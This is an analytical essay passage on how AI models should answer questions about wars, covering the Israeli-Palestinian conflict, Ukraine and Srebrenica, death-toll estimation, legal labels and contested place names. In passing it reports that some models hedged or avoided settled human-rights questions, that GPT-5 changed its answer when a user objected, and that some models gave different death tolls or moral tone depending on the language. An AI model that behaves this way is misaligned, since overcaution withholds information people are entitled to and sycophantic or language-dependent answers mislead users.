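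Some teachers tried the booklets in class, but neither side's education ministry adopted them, and in 2010 the Israeli ministry stopped a high school near Gaza from using them. These decisions reflect the ministries' concerns more than any flaw in the two-narratives rule. Officials didn't want pupils to read the other side's account at school, but an adult can ask an assistant for it without anyone's approval, unless the state blocks the assistant.

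But the two-column format has problems that carry over to AI. Each side writes its own column, so readers can't tell from the page which factual claims are accurate. A teacher can help students with that, but someone reading the same columns on a phone doesn't have that help. The format also presents a single view for each people, which leaves little room for an Israeli who thinks the Palestinian column is closer to the truth.

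The drafting process is also hard to copy. The teachers met for years, and each group could tell the other how its words came across. A model writes both columns by itself in a few seconds, and may produce a Palestinian narrative that reads well to an American but that few Palestinians would recognise as their own.

### Three kinds of pluralism

"Pluralism" also has several meanings. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three, and later researchers have mostly kept its terms.

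An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question in one reply. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.

That definition causes trouble in a war because it lets an answer count as reasonable through popularity alone. If a large share of Russians believe that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings, that claim qualifies, however bad the evidence for it. Sorensen and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They allow developers to impose further restrictions, warn of false balance, and suggest that the model report how much support each answer has or how certain it is. For conflicts, it would probably be better to count an answer as reasonable because it is popular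 only where evidence can't decide the matter.

Developers have several ways to build such a model. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, a base model drew on several smaller models, each representing a community, and another model then merged their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train a single small model to give the range of views directly.

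A steerably pluralistic model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a nationality or a school of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as this kind of steering. Someone has to decide which attributes are acceptable, and broad ones encourage stereotypes. For example, asking a model to answer "as a Turk would" about the Aegean assumes that about 85 million people share one opinion.

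A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as testing a survey on simulated respondents before paying for real ones. This would be a bad rule for answering questions about a war. Suppose one community has 30 million people, 80% of whom believe a certain claim, and the other has 10 million, 5% of whom believe it. Then 24.5 million of the 40 million believe the claim, so the model would assert it in about 61% of conversations. It would do so whether or not the claim is true, and chance would determine which answer a person in either community got.

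The result also depends on who counts as the population. If the two communities get equal weight regardless of size, the figure falls from 61% to 42.5%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgments define success: everyone's, a country's or region's, or a subgroup's. It also identifies a gap in research on Overton pluralism within a particular group, which matters for conflicts. An assistant with this kind of pluralism would describe the range of views among Israelis and the range among Palestinians, including the views of dissenters whom *Side by Side* left out.

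### An answer for each side

The case for separate answers begins with self-determination. The two main UN human rights covenants, both from 1966, open by recognising the right of all peoples to decide their political status and pursue their own cultural development. Countries write their own schoolbooks for much the same reason. If a company in California gives everyone the same account of their wars, the account will probably reflect Californian assumptions. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which earlier models' perspectives skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. Current models also share a lean, at least on Ukraine, which Chupilkin found in all 112 languages tested. Someone in Bamako or Jakarta might reasonably ask whether that lean reflects the evidence or just the Western press.

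Local law is another argument for separate answers, though its strength depends on the law in question. A company has to obey the law where it operates, and laws about history and war differ. Germany forbids denying the Holocaust, and an assistant can comply without misleading anybody. But a Russian law of March 2022 punishes "knowingly false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and that December a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for talking about Bucha in a YouTube stream. An assistant that followed that law would have to withhold the truth from the people who most need it.

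The main objection to giving each community its own answer is that the two lose their common facts. Steinert and Kazenwadel's audit of GPT-3.5 shows how this could happen, although nobody designed the model to behave that way. An Israeli and a Palestinian who asked it about the same airstrike would, on average, have received quite different death tolls. If they then argued about whether the strike was justified, they would disagree about how many people it had killed.

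Readers generally know which side a newspaper is on, but a person who asks ChatGPT a question in Hebrew has no particular reason to suspect that it gives a different figure in Arabic. This makes it harder to defend separate answers on the grounds that enemies have always read different newspapers. Separate answers would also spoil something valuable that those newspapers never offered, a source that people on both sides already use.

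Separate models would be a more honest version of the same idea. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity", after the marketplace of ideas. It requires people to know each system's biases and compare systems. To help them, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label", with different labels for different countries and languages. But they also cite evidence that a biased model can sway people who know about its bias. In a war, the people who would gain most from comparing a Russian assistant with a Ukrainian one often can't, because they can't read the other language or their government blocks the service.

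The separate-answers rule gets some things right. A good explanation of 1948 for a teenager in Haifa may have to start with what the word "Nakba" means. A teenager in Ramallah won't need that, but might need to hear how many of the soldiers on the other side had just survived the Holocaust. An assistant can fit the background, examples and tone of an answer to the reader while keeping its claims the same. It can also adopt a viewpoint when a user asks for one ("how would a Greek nationalist see this?"), since that user knows the answer reflects that viewpoint. The rule becomes a problem when the assistant guesses a viewpoint from the user's language and adopts it without telling them.

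### What the evidence supports

A model that follows the evidence rule treats people in both communities as adults who can cope with unwelcome facts. The rule also avoids a problem with neutrality that Fisher and colleagues point out. Information from different political camps can differ in quality, so a model that gives every camp equal space may have to include misinformation.

Critics of the rule usually ask who decides what the evidence supports. The question is fair because the evidence about a war depends on who can gather it. The Uppsala dataset that Steinert and Kazenwadel used misses strikes that no foreign outlet reported, and whoever controls a territory decides who may investigate there. Journalists and forensic teams could work in Bucha because Russian troops had left. In Mariupol, which Russia captured in May 2022, outside researchers have had to count graves from satellite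 images. An assistant that repeats only well-documented atrocities will therefore say less about those whose perpetrators still control the site.

Reporting gaps in the evidence along with the findings mostly fixes this. The fact that nobody has been able to investigate freely is often important in itself. A harder problem is that evidence does little to settle questions of meaning, such as whether Crimea is Russian in spirit.

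### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI comes closest to the evidence rule. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, the model should generally give relevant context, including laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But it should say plainly that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. Where several views exist, it should present the best arguments for each and give more space to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence.

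That last instruction has the same weakness as Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer. A claim can be widely accepted even when the evidence contradicts it, as with the Bucha denial in Russia, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The exception for human rights doesn't help much in a war either, because both sides generally agree that genocide is wrong and accuse each other of it.

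OpenAI also limits separate answers for each side. In ChatGPT, localisation may not override any rule above the lowest level of authority, which OpenAI calls "guideline", except to comply with the law. The rule that the model should be objective by default is above that level, so OpenAI may not tilt ChatGPT towards Türkiye for Turkish users. But the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so by the levels alone, OpenAI could localise ChatGPT to avoid a topic. Elsewhere in the same document, though, OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics among the kinds of steering that the model must never use to pursue an agenda of its own. The exception for legal compliance is a larger gap, although OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, which would at least let users know that an answer is incomplete.

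In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions like "Why did Ukraine stage Bucha?" On 29 October, it reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

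The new version also has more guidance on using context, such as past chats and stored memories. This could indirectly lead to separate answers for each side, for example if stored memories show that a user is Armenian and the model slants its account of Nagorno-Karabakh accordingly. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reads the guidance as an instruction to adjust to what is known about a user without overgeneralising. He found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with no change to the red-line principles, which include the limit on localisation. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

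Anthropic leans more towards the two-narratives rule. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it asks Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that the side would recognise and support. *Side by Side* met this standard by having each side write its own account. Anthropic asks a model to meet it alone, and only for "most viewpoints", which leaves some room to decline.

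Anthropic also publishes some of the character traits it has rewarded in training. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to inform people without pushing them to challenge their perspectives. Under the second trait, Claude would tell a Russian user what investigators found in Bucha but not lecture him about his government.

These aims fit American politics better than they fit a war, and Anthropic notes that its own test focused mainly on US political discourse. American conservatives and liberals disagree bitterly, but they mostly share courts, a census and a language. "Lack of consensus" is a much less useful reason to present multiple perspectives when the two sides are enemies, because each community may agree almost completely within itself and contradict the other on a matter that the evidence settles. If Claude looked for agreement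 between Russians and Ukrainians about Bucha, it wouldn't find any, and it would then present two perspectives where it should present a finding. Anthropic's separate demand for factual accuracy should prevent this, but Anthropic doesn't say in the post which requirement takes priority.

### One war, three questions

The rules are easiest to compare on a single conflict. In July 1948, Israeli forces captured the town of Lydda and expelled most of its Palestinian inhabitants. Older Israeli accounts often described Palestinians as leaving voluntarily or at their leaders' urging, but Israeli historians have since published the army's written order to expel the people of Lydda. A user might ask whether the expulsion happened (a question of fact), who is responsible for the Palestinian refugees of 1948 (blame), and whether 1948 was a liberation or a catastrophe (meaning).

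| Rule | Were the people of Lydda expelled? | Who is responsible for the refugees? | Liberation or catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Accounts differ" | Declines to judge | Declines to choose |
| Two narratives | Sets the expulsion next to the claim that people left by choice | Gives the Israeli case and the Palestinian case | Explains both |
| Separate answers | Yes in Arabic, something vaguer in Hebrew | Israel in Arabic, the Arab states in Hebrew | Catastrophe in Arabic, liberation in Hebrew |
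| Evidence | Yes, and cites the order | Lists who did what, and stops where historians disagree | Has little to add |

Only the evidence rule gives a good answer to the question about Lydda. The neutral answer, "accounts differ", is true but nearly useless, and setting two narratives side by side would present a documented order as a Palestinian claim. The two-narratives rule works best for the question about liberation or catastrophe, because both words accurately describe what the war did to different people. The neutral answer to that question isn't wrong, but it adds nothing to what the user already knows.

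The question about responsibility needs both of those rules. Evidence can establish that Israeli forces expelled people from some places, that people fled the fighting in others, and that Israel then prevented most of them from returning. It can also establish that Arab leaders rejected the UN's partition plan and that Arab states sent in their armies. Historians still disagree about how far the expulsions followed a plan. Even if they settled that, someone who puts most weight on who started the war would divide the blame differently from someone who puts most weight on who emptied the villages. After laying out the facts, an assistant can explain both ways of judging and make the best case for each.

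### A mixed rule

A mixed rule would take the best part of each approach. The assistant would report facts according to the evidence and make the same claims in every language. It would judge blame by one standard for both sides and say which standard it was using. When asked what the conflict means, it would describe each community's narrative in terms that community would accept, without giving a verdict. It would adapt its explanations to the reader without changing their substance.

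The rule has to apply to individual claims rather than whole questions, because most questions mix all three kinds of claim. One example is "Why did the Palestinians leave in 1948?" Under the two-narratives rule, an Israeli who asks this can dismiss the Palestinian column as the other side's story and never learn that the expulsion order exists. Under the evidence rule, a Palestinian who asks learns about the order but not why Israelis remember that year as a rescue. Under the mixed rule, both learn about the order, the rejection of partition and how each side remembers that year.

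Sorting the claims is the difficult part, and it isn't neutral. Each community has a reason to classify its weakest factual claims as "narrative" and its strongest opinions as "fact". Fisher and colleagues discuss using a decision tree to choose how a model should respond, but admit that the tree is hard to apply even to "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people interpret its questions differently. As an alternative, they consider letting users vote for the responses they prefer. Voting favours the majority, which would be a serious defect if the two communities were unequal in size.

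Models can also be too cautious, treating settled questions as open. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and decided that the right response was a direct answer. Of two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. These figures partly measure agreement with the researchers' own view of the right response. Anthropic's later models decline few political requests (3 to 5% in its November 2025 test, which used different questions), but a low refusal rate doesn't show that a model can distinguish settled questions from open ones.

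A workable test is to ask what would change an informed person's mind. If a document, a body count or a forensic report could, the claim is factual. If it would take a different legal or moral standard, the dispute is about blame. If even a different standard wouldn't, the dispute is probably about meaning. A factual claim is still factual when the evidence is missing, as with the number of people who died in Mariupol, which nobody knows.

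## Answering questions about deaths, blame and legal findings

A user who asks about a bombing usually wants to know how many people died, who did it and whether it was a crime. An assistant that follows the mixed rule can answer in five steps:

1. Say what the evidence establishes.
2. Attribute each disputed claim to whoever makes it.
3. Explain why the sources differ.
4. Date the figures.
5. Say how uncertain the answer is.

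An answer should start with the established facts because many people read only the first sentence. If it starts with two rival claims, those readers will think the matter is unresolved, even if a later sentence settles it.

### An invented airstrike

In this invented example, an air force bombs a small town on 3 March. The army reports 12 dead, all fighters, and the local health authority reports 41 dead. By 24 March, an independent monitor has verified the names of 33 dead, 21 of them civilians. A user asks how many people died.

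A falsely balanced answer:

> The army says 12 fighters died, while the local health authority says 41 people died. Nobody can know which figure is right.

A one-sided answer:

> The army massacred 41 civilians.

A sound answer:

> At least 33 people died, including at least 21 civilians. An independent monitor had confirmed all 33 names by 24 March, three weeks after the strike. The local health authority reports 41 dead, but the monitor has not confirmed the other eight. The army says 12 people died, all of them fighters, but the toll is higher than that if the monitor's list is right. It isn't clear whether the 12 people on the list who haven't been identified as civilians were fighters, and the total may still rise.

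The falsely balanced answer leaves out the only source that has published verified names and presents the death toll as unknowable. Giving the midpoint of 12 and 41 would be no better, because 26.5 is fewer people than the monitor has already named.

The one-sided answer uses the highest figure and adds that all the dead were civilians and that the army meant to kill them, neither of which the health authority said. "A precision strike killed 12 fighters" would be the same mistake in the army's favour.

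The sound answer is fair to the army because it leaves open the possibility that the army counted the fighters correctly and left out everyone else. The monitor has named 33 people and lists 21 of them as civilians. The remaining 12 match the army's figure, but that could be a coincidence.

People on both sides should get the same four numbers, the same account of who reported each one, the same date and the same doubts. The background can vary, because someone from the town knows who runs the health authority, while a reader on the other side may not. Either might need an explanation of how the monitor checks a name. As a rough test, if an editor deleted the background from both answers, each should be a faithful translation of the other.

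Doubts about a source belong in the fixed part, even though they look like background. Israeli officials and some Western media have often called Gaza's health ministry "Hamas-run" (The New Arab, *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*, 2026). The description is accurate and relevant, but if an assistant used it only in Hebrew, Hebrew speakers would have less reason to trust the same number.

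Moral comments belong there too. *High-Risk Memories* (2026), an audit of what older chatbots said about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, found that Google's Bard moralised in over 80% of its English answers about particular atrocities against Poles, but only a quarter as often in Russian. Google has since replaced Bard, but newer models can still be uneven in how seriously they describe a crime, as the section on legal words below explains.

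### How researchers count the dead

A named list records each victim individually. Gaza's health ministry lists each person's ID number, name, sex and age, so outsiders can check the list. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* checked it by matching the ID numbers against UN records. A named list misses bodies under rubble and people whose deaths nobody registers.

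Event datasets such as Uppsala's and Iraq Body Count draw on news reports of individual attacks. They are good at showing when and where people died. But *Iraq War mortality estimates*, a systematic review, says that Iraq Body Count probably undercounts deaths considerably because it relies on the news.

In a household survey, interviewers ask a random sample of families who lived with them before the war and what has happened to each person, then scale up the results. A survey can capture deaths that no hospital or newspaper recorded, but it reveals little about a single airstrike, and the estimate depends on which responses are used. One survey of 1,976 Iraqi households covered the war up to June 2011. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* estimates about 200,000 violent deaths based on everything respondents reported about their households, but 140,000 based on only deaths with certificates.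 A separate question about siblings also gives 140,000.

Researchers can also estimate how many deaths are missing from two lists by checking how far they overlap, a method called capture–recapture. If the lists have *a* and *b* names, with *m* names on both, then the total is roughly:

*N ≈ a × b / m*

If lists of 600 and 500 names have 300 names in common, the estimate is 1,000 deaths, 200 of which are on neither list. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If both lists come from the same hospitals, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

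Early figures change for ordinary reasons. Wounded people die, rescuers find bodies, and officials find duplicates and mistakes. Gaza's ministry once removed 1,852 names at once because it had accepted reports from an online form before a judicial review. The Algemeiner's *Gaza Health Ministry Revises War Death Toll, Removes Nearly 2,000 Names* (2025) quotes an analyst who saw no reason to suspect deliberate manipulation. The ministry later restored 474 of 1,295 names it had removed, according to Firstpost's *Gaza health ministry removes thousands of names from official war casualty list*. GDN Online explains that the ministry also adds missing people in batches when a judicial committee reports, so the toll can jump by hundreds on a day with little violence. If an assistant reports the jump without explaining it, some readers may suspect a new massacre and others may suspect fraud.

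### The death toll in Gaza

Health sources in Gaza put the death toll at 74,790 on 28 November 2026, according to Qatar News Agency's *Death Toll from Israeli Aggression Against Gaza Rises to 74,790* (2026). The best independent estimate covers the war only up to 5 January 2025. In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) estimated 75,200 violent deaths by that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The figure from Gaza's health ministry for the same period was 49,090, about 26,000 lower. A model that ignores the dates will wrongly report that the two sources agree. It would also be wrong to add those 26,000 deaths to the November 2026 total, since the ministry has been adding earlier deaths as it confirms them.

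The survey covered 2,000 households with 9,729 members, of whom 393 had reportedly died violently. Israeli restrictions and fighting kept the interviewers out of Gaza City, Rafah and the north, so they interviewed displaced people from those areas. One of the ten teams recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100, with a lower bound of 54,100, still above the ministry's count. The survey also missed families with no survivors and treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Both push the estimate down, while any exaggeration by respondents would push it up.

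These results are awkward for partisans on both sides, because they contradict both the claim that the ministry inflated the total and a projection of four indirect deaths for every violent one. Spagat and colleagues found only 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond what they would expect in peacetime, fewer than the projection implies. They did the survey before international monitors declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025, and they think the share of non-violent deaths has probably risen since.

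News reports of these studies can introduce errors. An earlier study in *The Lancet* found that the official count was about 40% below its estimate of the real toll, which makes the estimate about 64% higher than the count. The New Arab wrote that the estimate was about 40% higher. The University of Zurich's press release on the airstrike audit made a similar error, and a model that searches the news can easily repeat these mistakes.

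Israel's position also needs careful wording. *Israel military reported to accept death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza* (Ayyub, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Israeli media quoted senior officers who put the toll at around 70,000. The army replied that the published details did not reflect its official data. It is therefore too strong to say that Israel has admitted the toll, while saying that Israel rejects it leaves out the officers' estimate.

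The number of civilians is much less certain, because neither the ministry nor the survey separates them from fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compared a leaked army count of dead fighters with the ministry's total. Any fighter missing from the army's database would count as a civilian, which would make 83% too high. But L'Orient Today's *Health Ministry reports 2000-page list of the 58,380 killed by Israel* found that the ministry's list lacks some Hamas leaders, including Yahya Sinwar, and omissions like that would make 83% too low. Even an analysis by the Israeli organisation ICGS that praises the army's conduct estimates that 50 to 63% of the people the army killed were civilians, or between 1 and 1.7 civilians per fighter, after subtracting deaths that ICGS considers unrelated to the war. ICGS calls this a rough estimate.

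A sound short answer, in Hebrew or Arabic, might be:

> Gaza's health ministry had recorded 74,790 deaths by 28 November 2026. The real number is probably higher, because a household survey suggests the ministry missed about a third of violent deaths up to January 2025. The count includes civilians and fighters. Estimates of the civilian share range from about half to more than four-fifths, and Israel has not published its own breakdown.

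These percentages don't show whether a particular strike was lawful. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) explains that the legality of each attack depends on what commanders could reasonably have known when they ordered it.

### Genocide, occupation and aggression

All three words are legal terms, but they need different evidence. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a territory is occupied if a hostile army actually has authority over it. Occupation therefore depends mostly on who controls the land, and not on who deserves it. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes invading another state's territory. Nobody disputes that Russian troops crossed Ukraine's border in February 2022, so the argument is over whether Russia had a legal excuse, such as self-defence. In March 2022, 141 states voted for a resolution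 deploring Russia's aggression. The vote is strong evidence of what governments think, but it isn't a court ruling.

Genocide is harder to establish. The 1948 convention requires an intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Neither a high death toll nor a low one settles whether that intent existed. Governments seldom write it down, so judges usually have to infer it from what an army did. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it needn't be the army's only intent. An army could want both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group.

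The Rohingya case, which was still pending when Kryshtal wrote, shows how quickly a correct legal answer can go out of date. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court also accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment. The six dissenters agreed that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reported that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair.

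An assistant should now say, in Burmese as in English, that the court found Myanmar responsible for genocide. It can mention the dissent and the government's objection, but neither reopens the case, because the judgment is final. It also shouldn't overstate the ruling, since the court rejected the charge of direct and public incitement by 14 votes to one and did not find one of the four alleged kinds of genocidal act conclusively proved. A model trained before the ruling will get this wrong unless it searches, so if it doesn't search, it should say how recent its information is.

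Much of the confusion about Gaza comes from treating different kinds of legal statement as equivalent:

| Who is speaking | What the statement settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A court, in a final judgment | The legal question between the states in the case | Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya (2026) |
| A court, in a provisional order | What a state must do while the case continues | Israel must take steps to prevent genocide in Gaza (2024) |
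| A UN commission | What its investigators concluded, without binding anyone | Israel has committed genocide in Gaza (2025) |
| Scholars | What experts think, which carries more weight the more they agree | The International Association of Genocide Scholars reached the same conclusion (2025) |
| A government | Its own position | Israel denies committing genocide |

In its 2024 order, the International Court of Justice found it plausible that "at least some of the rights" of Palestinians under the Genocide Convention were at risk, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Long wait for decision in SA's genocide case at ICJ*. People often describe this as a finding of "plausible genocide", but Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC that the court had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible. The Citizen, a South African newspaper, reports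 that written arguments alone will run until May 2029.

A UN commission's finding matters more than a government's claim, because the commission's investigators interview witnesses and publish their reasons. But a commission's job differs from a court's. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) points out that the UN mission on Myanmar had a mandate to investigate, not to judge, so the court couldn't simply adopt its conclusions. The court found genocide eight years after the mission called for generals to be prosecuted for it. That counts in favour of trusting such missions, but it doesn't show how the court will rule on Gaza.

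The table doesn't rank statements by how likely they are to be true. No international court has ruled on the mass killing of Armenians in 1915, yet historians overwhelmingly call it genocide. An assistant that waited for a court ruling before saying so would be too cautious about one of the best-documented crimes of the last century.

It should also check each side's conduct against the same list of crimes. In the child-soldier scenario from Abboud and colleagues, the model left out genocide when Armenia was the aggressor, and it cited "other inhumane acts" where its answer about Azerbaijan named enslavement and persecution. A lawyer who saw only one of the answers might find it reasonable.

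### Wikipedia and due weight

Wikipedia's editors have years of practice writing about disputed events. When reliable sources disagree, their policy is to present what each says, "giving each side its due weight", as quoted in The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia. A view's weight depends on its prominence in reliable sources, so denial of the Bucha killings should not get more space just because it is popular in Russia.

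The English Wikipedia article "Gaza genocide" led to a dispute over this rule. In autumn 2025 its first line described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" as fact, in Wikipedia's own voice. An editor locked the page on 28 October after a series of disputes, according to Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025). Days later Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote that the article broke the neutrality policy because the claim was "highly contested". He wanted it to open by saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. The article relied on UN investigations, genocide scholars and human rights groups.

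Giving views due weight can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whose views to weigh. The finding of genocide has strong support among UN investigators and human rights groups, but opinion is much more divided if governments count too. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias* reported that Wales added that editors' consensus can't override neutrality. But on Wikipedia, the editors decide what neutrality requires.

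The rule also covers only how much space a view should get, not when the encyclopedia can state it as fact. Ten reports that rely on the same testimony may look like ten independent sources. Each language edition has its own editors, who may choose different sources and so give the same view a different weight. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) notes that chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia, so AI models can inherit any of these choices.

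Both openings would be flawed as an assistant's answer. The article's first line omits that the court hearing the case has yet to decide it. Wales's version is accurate but doesn't identify who said what, so a reader can't tell a UN commission from a friendly government. A better opening would be "A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects this, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled." Critics could fairly object that attributing a finding makes it sound weaker. An assistant should drop the attribution for the Armenian genocide, because historians overwhelmingly agree that it was a genocide. Nobody has a precise threshold for when to do that, and people on each side of a war will choose one that favors them.

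### When a community rejects the facts

Forensic teams have used DNA to identify nearly 7,000 of the roughly 8,000 men and boys killed at Srebrenica, but many Bosnian Serbs deny that the killings were genocide, and some deny their scale. A young man from Banja Luka, the largest city in the Serb-run part of Bosnia, might ask an assistant what happened at Srebrenica.

A Serbian user should get the same facts as someone from Sarajevo. To soften the facts for him, the assistant would have to guess his background, and Serbian and Bosnian are so similar that the alphabet he uses might be almost the only clue.

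Respect for him affects how the assistant explains those facts. It can offer evidence he has more reason to trust, such as the 2004 report in which a Bosnian Serb government commission acknowledged the killings. It should also say that the Bosnian Serb parliament rejected that report in 2018. It can separate the crime from the community by explaining that courts convicted particular people, and that in 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide but had not committed it. If he accepts that the killings happened and objects only to the word "genocide", he is making a legal argument, and the assistant can explain the courts' reasoning and the strongest criticism of it.

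He may also bring up the Serb civilians whom Bosniak forces killed in villages around Srebrenica earlier in the war. The assistant should answer fully, with the same care over names and numbers. It shouldn't mention these deaths in every answer about July 1995 as a counterweight, because they don't make the later killings any less certain.

If he still disagrees, the assistant can leave it there without lecturing him, but it shouldn't change its answer just because he objected, as GPT-5 did over the Arab Spring.

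## Choosing names, borders and words

An answer can get every fact right and still take a side through its wording. Suppose an Israeli living in the West Bank kills a Palestinian gunman. One writer might report that a "resident of Judea and Samaria" killed a "terrorist", and another that a "colonist" in "occupied Palestine" killed a "resistance fighter". Readers can tell which side each writer is on.

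### How a word takes a side

A place name can imply who owns the place. Israel's government uses the biblical name "Judea and Samaria", and people who prefer it often mean that Jews have an ancient right to the land. "West Bank" only describes the land's position beside the River Jordan, but it came into use when Jordan ruled there after 1948, so some Israelis don't find it neutral either. Koreans call two islets between Korea and Japan Dokdo, and the Japanese call them Takeshima. An English speaker who uses only one of these names seems to support that country's claim to the islets.

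Calling someone a "terrorist" condemns them as well as describing their method, which is violence against civilians for political ends. "Militant" means only that someone fights, so a victim's family may hear it as an excuse.

Grammar matters too. "Twelve villagers were killed in an explosion" leaves out who fired the missile, unlike "the air force killed twelve villagers". If nobody knows yet who fired, an assistant should say so. But if it names the attacker when one army shells a village and reports an "explosion" when the other army does, it favours the second army. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025), an analysis of news coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, found regional differences in whom reports present as attackers and victims.

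Removing loaded words doesn't always remove the slant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used a language model to compare how Russian and Ukrainian state media cover Crimea. The Ukrainian outlets describe the Kerch Strait Bridge, which joins Crimea to Russia, as leading to "illegally-annexed" territory, while the Russian outlets write about the bridge's technical specifications and construction milestones. The Russian outlets also report that 96.77% of voters supported joining Russia in the 2014 referendum. An assistant could repeat that figure in neutral language and still mislead people if it didn't add that Russian troops already controlled the peninsula when the vote was held.

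### Four ways to name a disputed place

An assistant can use the name the user chose, which is polite and easy to do, and most people don't want a chatbot to correct their vocabulary. But users who choose different names may then each conclude that the assistant agrees with them. The names may also cover different areas. The UN counts East Jerusalem as part of the West Bank, while the Israeli government's "Judea and Samaria" excludes it. More than 200,000 Israelis live in East Jerusalem, so an assistant that swaps one name for the other without checking its figures can get the number of settlers badly wrong.

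The assistant could also use the name that an international body such as the UN uses. It then doesn't have to choose a name itself, and everyone gets the same one. However, governments vote on much of what the UN says, so a community that usually loses those votes may not accept its vocabulary. The UN also doesn't always pick a single name. For example, it writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" for the islands that Britain and Argentina dispute.

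Giving both names tells each reader what the other side calls the place. Repeating both in every sentence is clumsy, so it's better for the assistant to give both once and then use one, though one side's name still has to come first. The two names also don't always deserve equal treatment. Russian officials call the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut "Artyomovsk", its Soviet-era name, and an assistant that wrote "Bakhmut/Artyomovsk" would treat an invading army's choice as an equal alternative.

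Finally, the assistant can describe the place. The German broadcaster DW introduces the West Bank as lying between Israel and Jordan, on the western bank of the Jordan River. Descriptions are useful on first mention, but they are long, and a reader can't easily search for "the islets that Korea and Japan both claim". They work better for people, since "the man who shot the bus passengers" is more informative than "terrorist" or "militant".

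### A broadcaster's rule and a map's borders

The BBC lets its journalists use "terrorist" only when they quote or cite somebody else, and it applies this rule for its whole audience. Jewish News' *BBC issues new reporting guidelines to staff covering the Israel-Palestine conflict* quotes a staff briefing, which explains that the word can be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". The briefing also tells staff to consult editors and specialists before changing agreed terms.

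The rule applies even to groups that British law designates as terrorist. Hamas is a proscribed terrorist organisation in the UK, as Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting* notes, but in 2025 the BBC's complaints unit ruled against a presenter who had called it a "terror group" on air. JNS uses the label itself. Its report on the ruling, *‘BBC’ censures presenter for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’*, appeared under a photograph with a caption that began "Hamas terrorists".

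The BBC's reporters use the word "terrorist" only when they attribute it to a named speaker. They can still report that Hamas gunmen killed hundreds of people at a music festival, which is more damning than the label. Critics say that the BBC sanitises murder, and they would have a point if its reporters replaced "terrorist" with something vague. An AI assistant could adopt the rule almost unchanged, but it would have to treat both sides the same way and also attribute "terrorist state" to a named speaker.

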